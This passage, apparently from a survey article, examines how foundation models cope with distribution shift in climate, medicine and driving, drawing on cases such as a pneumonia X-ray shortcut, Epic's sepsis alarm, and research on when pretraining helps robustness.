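# Foundation models under distribution shift in climate, medicine and driving

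## Distribution shift, foundation models and the three fields

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a language model whose training text stops before 2023. When asked which team Lionel Messi plays for, the model may give Paris Saint-Germain a higher probability than Inter Miami, because Messi changed clubs after the training text ends.

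Most published accuracy figures rest on the assumption that nothing of this kind happens. A developer sets part of the data aside, trains on the rest, and reports how often the model is right on the part set aside. That figure predicts performance in use only if the training examples and the future cases are independent draws from the same distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption, for independent and identically distributed). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes out what happens when the assumption fails. Let P be the distribution of inputs and correct answers in development, and Q the distribution in use. The expected error of a model f in use is then

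$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P \to Q}(f)$$

where R_P(f) is its expected error under the development conditions and Δ is the price of changing conditions. A test on held-out data estimates R_P(f) and carries no information about Δ. Zhao gives three reasons why Δ may be large: the new inputs lie in a region the training data never covered, the correct answers follow a different rule (as with Messi's club), or the model relies on a shortcut that predicted the answer only in the training data.

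Δ can also be close to zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of AI failure modes, points out that a difference between distributions does not by itself establish failure, since the effect depends on which features change and how robust the system is to those changes. A system can also fail on inputs that look familiar, because the relation between input and answer can change. Anyone who applies a test result to a new setting therefore needs to justify why it should hold there. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that, in regulation, a claim about future performance needs substantive assumptions that link the evaluation data to later use.

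### Foundation models and how people adapt them

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The first stage, called pretraining, usually needs no human labels because the training task comes from the data themselves. The language model BERT, for instance, learned by predicting words hidden from a sentence. When they don't have to label data, developers can pretrain on far more of it, and on far more varied data, than any single task could supply.

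After pretraining, a developer can adapt the model to one task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on data for that task, such as X-rays labelled with diagnoses. Some models can also follow a prompt, a description of the task in ordinary words, without any change to their parameters. Use is called zero-shot when the user supplies no training examples of the task.

Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the whole sequence with a model that estimates poverty from satellite images. Its developers pretrain it on unlabelled images from across the world, fine-tune it on labelled examples from Nigeria, and then apply it in Malawi, where labels are scarce. Malawi, unlike Nigeria, is out-of-distribution for the fine-tuned model, but the pretraining images covered it too. Most of the hope that foundation models will cope with distribution shift is based on this overlap.

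### Why climate, medicine and driving

*How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) names climate modelling, biomedicine and autonomous driving as fields where generalization under shift is crucial. Its experiments covered natural images, medicine and molecules, with much weaker results on the last two. Grouping climate, medicine and driving is still sensible, because they share some awkward properties.

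Conditions naturally change in all three fields. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) observes that the data distributions in development and operation are not static, and that once they diverge, the assumptions used to build a model no longer hold. A typical climate case is a model trained on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, which must forecast a summer hotter than any in that record. In medicine, the usual case is a model used at a second hospital, where the scanners, patients and test-ordering habits are different.

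Driving services cause their own distribution shift when they expand. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) listed rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures among the conditions its robotaxi system already handled, and described work to extend it to snowier winters. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the company was opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the total to 14 cities. A driving system also affects its own inputs, because a car that brakes late or pulls out early gets into situations that a more cautious driver would not.

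Errors in these fields can kill. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites studies that associate each hour of delay in treating sepsis, a runaway response to infection that damages the organs, with a 4% increase in mortality. The cases that matter most are also rare, and an average over all days, patients or miles mostly reflects the ordinary ones. A forecasting model can therefore score well over a year and still miss the one storm that destroys a town, and a driving system can log many uneventful miles before it encounters a flooded road. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the more general point that changes concentrated in rare but consequential cases may matter even while aggregate performance stays stable.

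### A pneumonia detector and a sepsis alarm

Two well-known medical cases from before foundation models show why distribution shift matters, though both are more complicated than the usual one-line summary.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a patient-care network in Indiana. They did not train the pneumonia models on the Indiana images, which they kept as an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with the disease above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

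| Training data | AUC on NIH | AUC on Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of the five comparisons, the models did significantly better on new images from the sources they were trained on than on images from elsewhere. The widest gap is in the bottom row, where the model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 is misleading, because the same model scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. It therefore did no worse in Indiana than at either of the sites it was trained on.

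The explanation is that pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images carried the diagnosis, than at NIH, where 1.2% did. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using only the hospital, would give an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

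To test whether models rely on such a difference, the team built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases from each. Models that scored higher at the training hospitals tended to score lower in Indiana. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model scored 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients had pneumonia, the score rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

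The exact sizes are uncertain. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, which leaves wide margins of error, and the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images marked cases as positive more readily than the labelling at the other two sources did. The mechanism still seems well supported. The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but this did not stop them from learning the shortcut.

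The sepsis case involves a much simpler model at much larger scale. Epic Systems, which makes the records software used by 56% of US hospitals and health systems, sold a sepsis alarm based on a form of logistic regression. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a validation of the alarm on about 38,000 University of Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The alarm went off for nearly one patient in five but missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that a patient who triggered an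 alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay, so clinicians would need to examine eight such patients to find one case.

Part of that gap comes from different definitions of sepsis rather than the change of hospital. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after clinicians had acted. An alarm that goes off after a doctor has ordered treatment can score well under Epic's definition but be of little help to the doctor. Singh said that Epic was not wrong in its own analysis, and that the two sides differed over what counts as the onset of sepsis.

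The rest of the evidence does point to shift. In outside validations, this first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

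The second version of Epic's sepsis model lets each hospital tune it to its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, better than the first version at every site. But the score threshold at which the model detected 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across sites, so a threshold that suits one hospital could be badly wrong at another, even after local tuning. All four sites had tuned the model, so the study could not measure how it performs without tuning. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still running the first version.

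### The hope for pretraining and the early reservations

Zech's networks and Epic's alarm learned their tasks from a few institutions' data. An obvious remedy is to train a model on much broader data before it learns the task, and Bommasani and colleagues called foundation models "a particularly promising approach to robustness". Their leading evidence was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a large and varied collection of images with accompanying text. CLIP and a standard image classifier both scored 76% on ImageNet, but CLIP's accuracy was 6 percentage points higher on a newly collected version of the test and 35 points higher on sketches of the same objects. Other techniques for improving robustness had barely improved results on such tests.

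Kumar, who had co-written the robustness chapter for Bommasani and colleagues, went further in his doctoral thesis, *Foundation models for robust machine learning* (2023). He described pretraining followed by adaptation as "a principled solution" to the drops in accuracy that models show in new countries and hospitals. But he also found that the standard way of fine-tuning can distort what a model learned in pretraining.

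Bommasani and colleagues did not expect foundation models to solve every problem of distribution shift, and they set out two broad reservations. One concerned spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the answer that hold in the training data but not in use. Examples include the hospital token on an X-ray and the marks that doctors draw in surgical ink around suspicious skin lesions.

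Zhao's toy model shows why spurious links are hard to remove. Suppose one feature determines the correct answer everywhere, while a second agrees with the answer with probability p, which varies from place to place. If p is 0.95 throughout the training data, a model that uses only the second feature is right 95% of the time there, but only half the time in a place where p is 0.5. The training data cannot reveal this problem if p is the same throughout, and more data from the same sources will not help, though data from places where p differs might. This is the strongest argument for broad pretraining, and Bommasani and colleagues accepted that varied data can help when a spurious link holds in only some of the data. They added that pretraining can also introduce biases, which every model adapted from the pretrained one may inherit, and that larger models alone do not solve the problem.

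Bommasani and colleagues also had reservations about extrapolation, especially across time. Language models at the time could not keep up with changes in the world or in language without retraining. It is unclear how far this limitation applies to the three fields. A model cannot learn from 2022 text which club Messi would join next, but the physics of the atmosphere stays the same as the climate warms, so a model could in principle learn something from past weather that still holds in a hotter world. Whether models do learn it has to be tested. Bommasani and colleagues also warned that CLIP did poorly on satellite images when used zero-shot, and that pretraining on ImageNet did little for large models on medical images.

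### Broad pretraining and sheer size

Much of the evidence from weather and driving concerns large models that are not foundation models in the sense used here, because they had no broad pretraining stage before they learned their task. A typical learned weather model is trained on a single reanalysis dataset to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. Many driving systems learn to drive from recordings of driving. The developers of such models may well call them foundation models.

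The difference affects what a result can prove. If a weather model of this type underestimates a record heatwave, the failure shows a limit of learning from the weather data it was trained on, and is not evidence against broad pretraining. If a driving system copes well in a city it has never seen, the reason may be the quantity of driving data, the sensors or detailed maps. Some systems mix the two approaches, such as a driving system that starts from a pretrained vision-language model. For these, the informative experiment is to train the same architecture on the same task data with and without the pretraining. Without that comparison, good performance under shift is evidence about the whole system, and it is hard to say how much pretraining contributed.

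## Working out which shifts pretraining can help with

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) compared image classifiers with and without pretraining. They proposed as a rule of thumb that pretraining can help a model extrapolate beyond the data for its task but doesn't correct biases within those data. Applying the rule requires knowing which of these problems a given shift poses.

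### In-support and out-of-support shifts

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift in-support when any input that turns up in use could reasonably have appeared in the task data (the data used to train or fine-tune a model for its task, excluding pretraining data). They call it out-of-support when some inputs could not have appeared there.

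If 90% of the cats in a classifier's task data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the model will probably learn to treat a sofa as evidence of a cat. It will then do badly if those proportions are reversed when the model is used. This is an in-support shift, because the task data already included every combination of animal and setting. If all the task photos show daylight and the model has to work at night, the shift is out-of-support, because the lighting is new.

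The word "reasonably" matters in this definition. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) points out that when inputs have many features, most test points lie outside the convex hull of the training data, the region the training points enclose. If all such points were out-of-support, almost every new photograph would be. Under Cohen-Wang and colleagues' looser definition, a photo of an unfamiliar cat on an unfamiliar sofa is in-support because the process that collected the training photos could easily have produced it.

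Older terms partly overlap with these two. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer stays the same. *Contextures* (2025), a work on the theory of representation learning, divides covariate shift by support into subpopulation shift, where all the inputs are of kinds the training data contained, and domain generalization, where some may be new. In label shift, the share of each answer changes but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Label shift is in-support as long as every answer occurred in training. Shifts that break a spurious correlation are usually in-support too, as with the indoor cats.

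Typical shifts from the three fields sort as follows:

| Field | In-support | Out-of-support |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and climate | More frequent heatwaves, none stronger than those on record | A summer hotter than any on record |
| Medicine | A winter with more pneumonia at the same hospital | Images from a new type of scanner |
| Driving | More night trips in a city where the fleet already drove at night | Snow, for a system trained only in warm cities |

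Many real shifts combine both types. When Zech's pneumonia networks were applied to images from Indiana, the images came from an unfamiliar source and the link between hospital and diagnosis no longer held. A correlation can also be so strong that breaking it produces out-of-support inputs. Carbon dioxide and ocean temperature have risen together, so a simulation that raises only one of them creates a combination that the historical record hardly contains. The distinction does not cover changes in the correct answer. A new clinical definition of sepsis can make a model wrong about patients identical to those in its training data.

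### Effective robustness

A pretrained model may do better under shift because it is better at the task in general. Effective robustness measures performance under shift with this advantage removed. Among models trained from scratch, higher accuracy on ordinary test data goes with higher accuracy under many shifts, largely regardless of architecture and training settings. The relationship is close to a straight line when both accuracies are on a probit scale. The probit, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0 and 84.1% becomes 1.

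Researchers fit the line, with slope a and intercept b, to models trained from scratch. The effective robustness (ER) of a model M is then its actual accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that the line predicts:

$$\text{ER}(M) = \text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(M) - \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(M)) + b\big)$$

Acc_ref is accuracy on ordinary test data, and Acc_shift is accuracy under shift. The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. Models A and B were trained from scratch, and C and D were pretrained.

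| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Predicted accuracy under shift | Actual accuracy under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (from scratch) | 69.1% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 0 |
| B (from scratch) | 93.3% | 75.8% | 75.8% | 0 |
| C (pretrained) | 84.1% | 61.8% | 70.0% | 8.2 points |
| D (pretrained) | 93.3% | 75.8% | 75.8% | 0 |

On the probit scale, A is at (0.5, −0.1) and B is at (1.5, 0.7), so the line through them has slope 0.8 and intercept −0.5. Model C has an ordinary accuracy of 84.1%, which is 1 on the probit scale. The line therefore predicts 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.3 under shift, or an accuracy of 61.8%. C reaches 70.0%, 8.2 points above that prediction.

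Model D has no effective robustness but is still more accurate than C under the shift. Effective robustness therefore shows whether pretraining added robustness, but it is a poor guide to which model to deploy. The size of the drop also matters, since a gain of 4 points is large if the shift lowers accuracy by 5 points and small if it lowers accuracy by 25. The measure works only if the from-scratch models fall on a line, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose shifts where they do.

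### What the starting weights can change

The argument for the rule begins with logistic regression, the type of model used in Epic's first sepsis alarm. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products to get a score s, and converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Pretraining affects the model only by setting w_init, the weights from which training on the task data starts.

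Cohen-Wang and colleagues make two assumptions. First, the training inputs all lie in a subspace W_ref that has fewer dimensions than there are features, which means that some features, or combinations of features, never vary in the task data. Second, the training loss has a minimum, which rules out task data that the model could classify perfectly. They prove that gradient descent, with a suitable step size, then arrives at

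$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}} w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the task data. The second is the part of the starting weights orthogonal to the task data, and training does not change it.

The proof is short in outline. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by some number. Every such sum lies in W_ref, so the part of the weights orthogonal to W_ref never changes. Within W_ref the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point that gradient descent reaches from any start.

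Suppose, for example, that a model predicts floods from snowmelt and from rainfall, measured as a deviation from normal. All its task data come from places without snow, so snowmelt is zero in every training example. Training brings the rainfall weight to 2, whatever its starting value, but leaves the snowmelt weight unchanged. That weight might start at 0 in a model trained from scratch and at 1.5 in one pretrained on snowier regions.

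| Rainfall, snowmelt | Flood probability, weights (2, 0) | Flood probability, weights (2, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 88% | 88% |
| −1, 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1, 2 | 88% | 99% |
| −1, 2 | 12% | 73% |

The two models give the same score wherever there is no snowmelt, but their scores can differ widely where there is some. In the last row, the pretrained model scores 2 × (−1) + 1.5 × 2 = 1, while the model trained from scratch scores −2.

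The theorem also explains why pretraining would not correct a bias. If rainfall and snowmelt both varied in the task data, the inputs would span the whole plane. No direction would be orthogonal to them, so the starting weights would not affect the final weights. A misleading feature that helped to predict the training answers would then get the same weight with or without pretraining.

The theorem does not guarantee that the inherited weight is a good one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite work by Salman and colleagues on a model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Tennis balls are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10, yet the fine-tuned model remained highly sensitive to them, while a model trained from scratch was not. If tennis balls began to appear in the images, pretraining would make the model less robust.

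### Tests on ImageNet

The rule comes from logistic regression, so it needs evidence from deep networks too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 78 image classifiers trained from scratch on ImageNet and 55 pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. They used two test sets: ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of object. Some pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch. But on ImageNet-V2, the highest effective robustness of any pretrained model was 1.80%, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs.

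The 55 models were all fine-tuned, whereas CLIP was zero-shot when it led by 6 points on a newly collected ImageNet test, a result Bommasani and colleagues offered as evidence for foundation models. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. A zero-shot model cannot absorb biases from the task data because it never trains on that data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that zero-shot models are often more robust than fully fine-tuned ones, though usually less accurate on ordinary test data.

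ImageNet-V2 and the sketches differ in many ways, so the team also built four artificial shifts from ImageNet. For the baseline, they measured one network trained from scratch at different stages of its training. They compared this baseline with two pretrained models, which they fine-tuned in several ways.

| Shift | Task data | Images in use | Type | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
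| Spurious tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support | Near zero |
| Label shift | 500 of the 1,000 classes make up 20% of images | The same classes make up 80% | In-support | Near zero |
| Unseen tint | No added tint | Random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

The results match the rule closely. Very light fine-tuning did preserve some effective robustness to the spurious tint, but accuracy was generally lower both with and without the shift.

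Natural shifts are harder to classify, because a set of sketches includes some that look almost like photographs. The team therefore split each natural test set with a classifier. They trained it to tell ImageNet images from images in the shifted set, and adjusted its output so that its stated probabilities matched how often it was right. For any image x, those probabilities give a density ratio, which measures how much more likely the image is under the task distribution than under the shifted one:

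$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{shift}}(x)} = \frac{p(\text{ref}\mid x)}{p(\text{shift}\mid x)} \cdot \frac{p(\text{shift})}{p(\text{ref})}$$

The last fraction corrects for the number of images from each set. If the sets are the same size and the classifier gives an image a 10% chance of coming from ImageNet, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Cohen-Wang and colleagues put images with a ratio below 0.2 in the out-of-support group and the rest in the in-support group.

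Pretrained models had much higher effective robustness in the out-of-support group than in the in-support group, both on the sketches and on a third set, ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and cartoons. This remained true after the team reweighted the images to make the two groups equally difficult. The in-support groups were small, though, with 162 of 50,889 sketches and 588 of 30,000 ImageNet-R images.

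ImageNet-V2 fits this pattern less well. The classifier put 8,080 of its 10,000 images in the out-of-support group, but pretraining barely helped with those either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-V2 looks so much like ImageNet that extrapolation wasn't the main difficulty, and that the new images may just be harder. That is plausible, since people can hardly tell the two groups apart, but it means that pretraining won't necessarily help with images labeled out-of-support.

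The density ratio has another weakness in medicine and climate applications. It compares how often an input appears in the task data with how often it appears in the new setting, so a low value does not mean that the input was absent from the task data. Suppose a disease with a distinctive appearance rises from 1% of scans to 10%, and nothing else changes. This is a pure label shift, and the training data contained plenty of such scans, but their ratio is about 0.1, so a threshold of 0.2 would label them out-of-support.

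Two further experiments tested the part of the rule about bias. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender to predict hair colour. A CLIP model fine-tuned on CelebA had very little effective robustness on the group where it did worst. In the second experiment, a model trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 had to classify images from 2016 and 2017 in every region of the world. Pretraining and a method for correcting dataset bias each helped, and they corrected errors on largely different images.

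### Learning from a few counterexamples

The most serious challenge to the rule comes from language models. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) examines the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, a common training set for the task, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually does follow from it. The HANS test set includes pairs where it does not, such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists".

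| Model | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, from scratch | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| ESIM, an older network without pretraining | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| BERT-base, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| RoBERTa-large, pretrained on ten times as much text | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Tu and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness, but the first two rows suggest that ordinary accuracy alone does not explain the gain. ESIM scored 10 points higher than the from-scratch BERT on MNLI but was still at chance on HANS. So pretraining appears to have helped with a spurious correlation, contrary to the rule.

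The explanation is that MNLI's 393,000 training pairs include 727 counterexamples, where the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. Tu and colleagues removed pairs without entailment, starting with those that had the most word overlap. As they removed more, every model got worse on HANS, and when the removals reached 6.4% most pretrained models were near chance. Removing the same number of random examples did no harm. The pretrained models had learned from a few exceptions that models trained from scratch could not use.

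Models need more exceptions when the exceptions are subtler. Another training set, for recognizing paraphrases, had 247 counterexamples in which the same words in a different order meant something else. Pretraining made almost no difference here. Models scored between 36% and 43% on the matching test with pretraining, and about 41% without it. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each type, the models soon reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on the reordered sentences.

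Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in their own tint experiment. When they raised the share of images with a class-specific tint from 50% to 90%, pretrained models did gain some effective robustness. They argue that such a shift is close to out-of-support because so few training images break the pattern, and that pretraining helps the model extrapolate from those few. This argument makes the rule harder to refute, because any in-support shift where pretraining helps can be called nearly out-of-support. In practice, it helps to count the training examples that break the pattern. In Zech's most skewed training set, only about 10 of the 10,000 NIH patients had pneumonia, and networks pretrained on ImageNet still relied on the hospital as a cue.

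The linear theorem cannot account for this effect, because in it the starting weights have no influence once the task data vary in every direction, however rare the exceptions are. It also excludes task data that a model can fit perfectly, although large networks often fit their data perfectly. Two papers from 2026 extend the analysis to diagonal linear networks, in which the weight on each feature is a product of separately trained numbers. These networks still make linear predictions, but they train more like deep networks.

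*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that is reset before fine-tuning so that it predicts zero for every input. In plain logistic regression, this reset would erase everything learned in pretraining. In the paper's network, however, the features that mattered in pretraining can keep larger internal weights, and fine-tuning then favours solutions that use them. The outcome depends on the scale of the initial weights. In two of the four regimes the paper describes, pretraining has no influence. In the third, the network reuses old features without learning new ones. In the fourth, it reuses and refines old features, and this regime works best when the new task needs some of the same features as the old one.

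*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) works out how much pretraining can reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose the answer depends on s out of d possible features, and pretraining has already found all but m of them. In the ideal case, with no noise and no wrongly inherited features, fine-tuning needs on the order of s + m log d examples, whereas a standard method without pretraining needs on the order of s log d. With a million features, 100 relevant ones and 10 still to find, that is about 240 examples instead of 1,380, ignoring constants. But wrongly inherited features can survive fine-tuning, as in the tennis ball example.

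The two papers suggest a plausible mechanism for the results on HANS, although neither studies distribution shift directly. Learning a rare exception amounts to learning from a small dataset, which is where pretrained features help most.

### Bias in models used zero-shot

The rule concerns biases in the task data. Without fine-tuning, the biases come from the pretraining data, so changing those data might help. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public vision-language models zero-shot. Besides ImageNet and CelebA, they used UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures showing city and country cars against city or country backgrounds, next to objects such as a traffic light or a cow. They measured bias by accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as country cars in a city street beside a traffic light.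 The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that two rankings of the models agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models did better on ImageNet, but size hardly predicted how well a model resisted two misleading cues at once. When only model size varied, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, which tests this resistance, though results varied widely. Training data mattered more. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. These models also differed in other ways, but comparisons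 that changed only the dataset also favoured larger and better-filtered data.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models and more pretraining data cannot by themselves overcome dataset bias. For zero-shot models, the results of Sarridis and colleagues support the claim about size, but more and better pretraining data do seem to help. It is uncertain how far this applies to X-rays or road scenes. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one spurious correlations benchmark often do poorly on another, and they recommend relying on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

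A small amount of task training can reintroduce bias even when the pretrained features are good. *How robust are pre-trained models to distribution shift?* starts by observing that the linear head, the final layer that turns features into answers, can learn spurious correlations of its own. A poor result after fine-tuning therefore does not show that the pretrained features caused it.

### Where the pretraining data end

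Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, study how transformers, the architecture behind most language models, learn a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. They prove that a large enough transformer with enough pretraining data learns at the best possible rate even when the mix of tasks shifts, but only if the new tasks lie within the support of the pretraining distribution. Their measure of shift, the chi-squared divergence, becomes infinite if the new distribution includes tasks that pretraining could never have produced.

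Cohen-Wang and colleagues ask whether an input lies outside the support of the task data, and Ma and colleagues ask whether a task lies within the support of the pretraining data. Together, their results suggest that pretraining helps most when conditions are new to the task data but familiar from pretraining, as when a poverty model fine-tuned on Nigeria is applied to the satellite images of Malawi.

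Performance can collapse quickly outside the pretraining data. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer trained to continue straight-line functions on inputs between 0 and 1. It was accurate on that range but degraded sharply on inputs between −1 and 0, even though those inputs are no larger in magnitude. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) makes the general point that, without assumptions about how the old and new conditions are related, the data cannot determine the right answer outside the range they cover. For a warming climate, one such assumption could be that the physics of the atmosphere stays the same.

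Broader pretraining data extend the range of shifts a model can handle, but with a trade-off. Azizian and Hasan (2026) show in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that pretraining distributions with heavier tails, which contain more extreme tasks, make it easier for a model to identify an unusual task from its prompt, but worsen generalization when pretraining data are limited.

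*Contextures* argues that studying in-support shifts is enough for foundation models, partly because pretraining sets are so large that a truly new input is very unlikely. This is reasonable for photographs of cats, but much less convincing for a summer hotter than any on record or a scanner released after pretraining ended.

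## Checking whether the pretraining data already covered the deployment conditions

Because pretraining helps most with conditions it covered, anyone relying on a pretrained model needs to know what its pretraining data contained. A model pretrained on web-scale data may look robust because it learned features that carry over to new conditions, or because it had already seen the conditions that a test treats as new. Sketches, for instance, are new to a model trained on ImageNet photographs but common on the web.

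If the features carry over, the model should still do well under conditions missing from the pretraining data. If earlier exposure explains the robustness instead, the model should do little better under those conditions than one trained on ImageNet alone. Most of the evidence concerns CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, but researchers can train their own versions on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs.

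### Narrowing down the cause of CLIP's robustness

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, captions used in training, text prompts used after training, and the contrastive loss. This loss rewards a model for placing matching items close together and mismatched ones far apart.

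Earlier work had ruled out dataset size as the explanation for CLIP's robustness, because training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. To test whether the captions explained it, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model on the captions and another on the class labels of the same images. The two models were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

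They also ran the opposite test on about 15 million Flickr images. They pretrained a model on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on labels found by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same images with full captions. The two models had similar effective robustness. Changing the prompts helped no more than mixing in random guesses would. Models trained on ImageNet with various contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness.

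That left the training distribution as the remaining explanation. But a broad distribution could help in either of the two ways, and this result does not show which.

### Removing near-duplicates, then a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for copies of test images in the training data. They measured how alike two images were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the lists of numbers a CLIP model computes from them. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy also rose with similarity. A CLIP model correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close match in its training data and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

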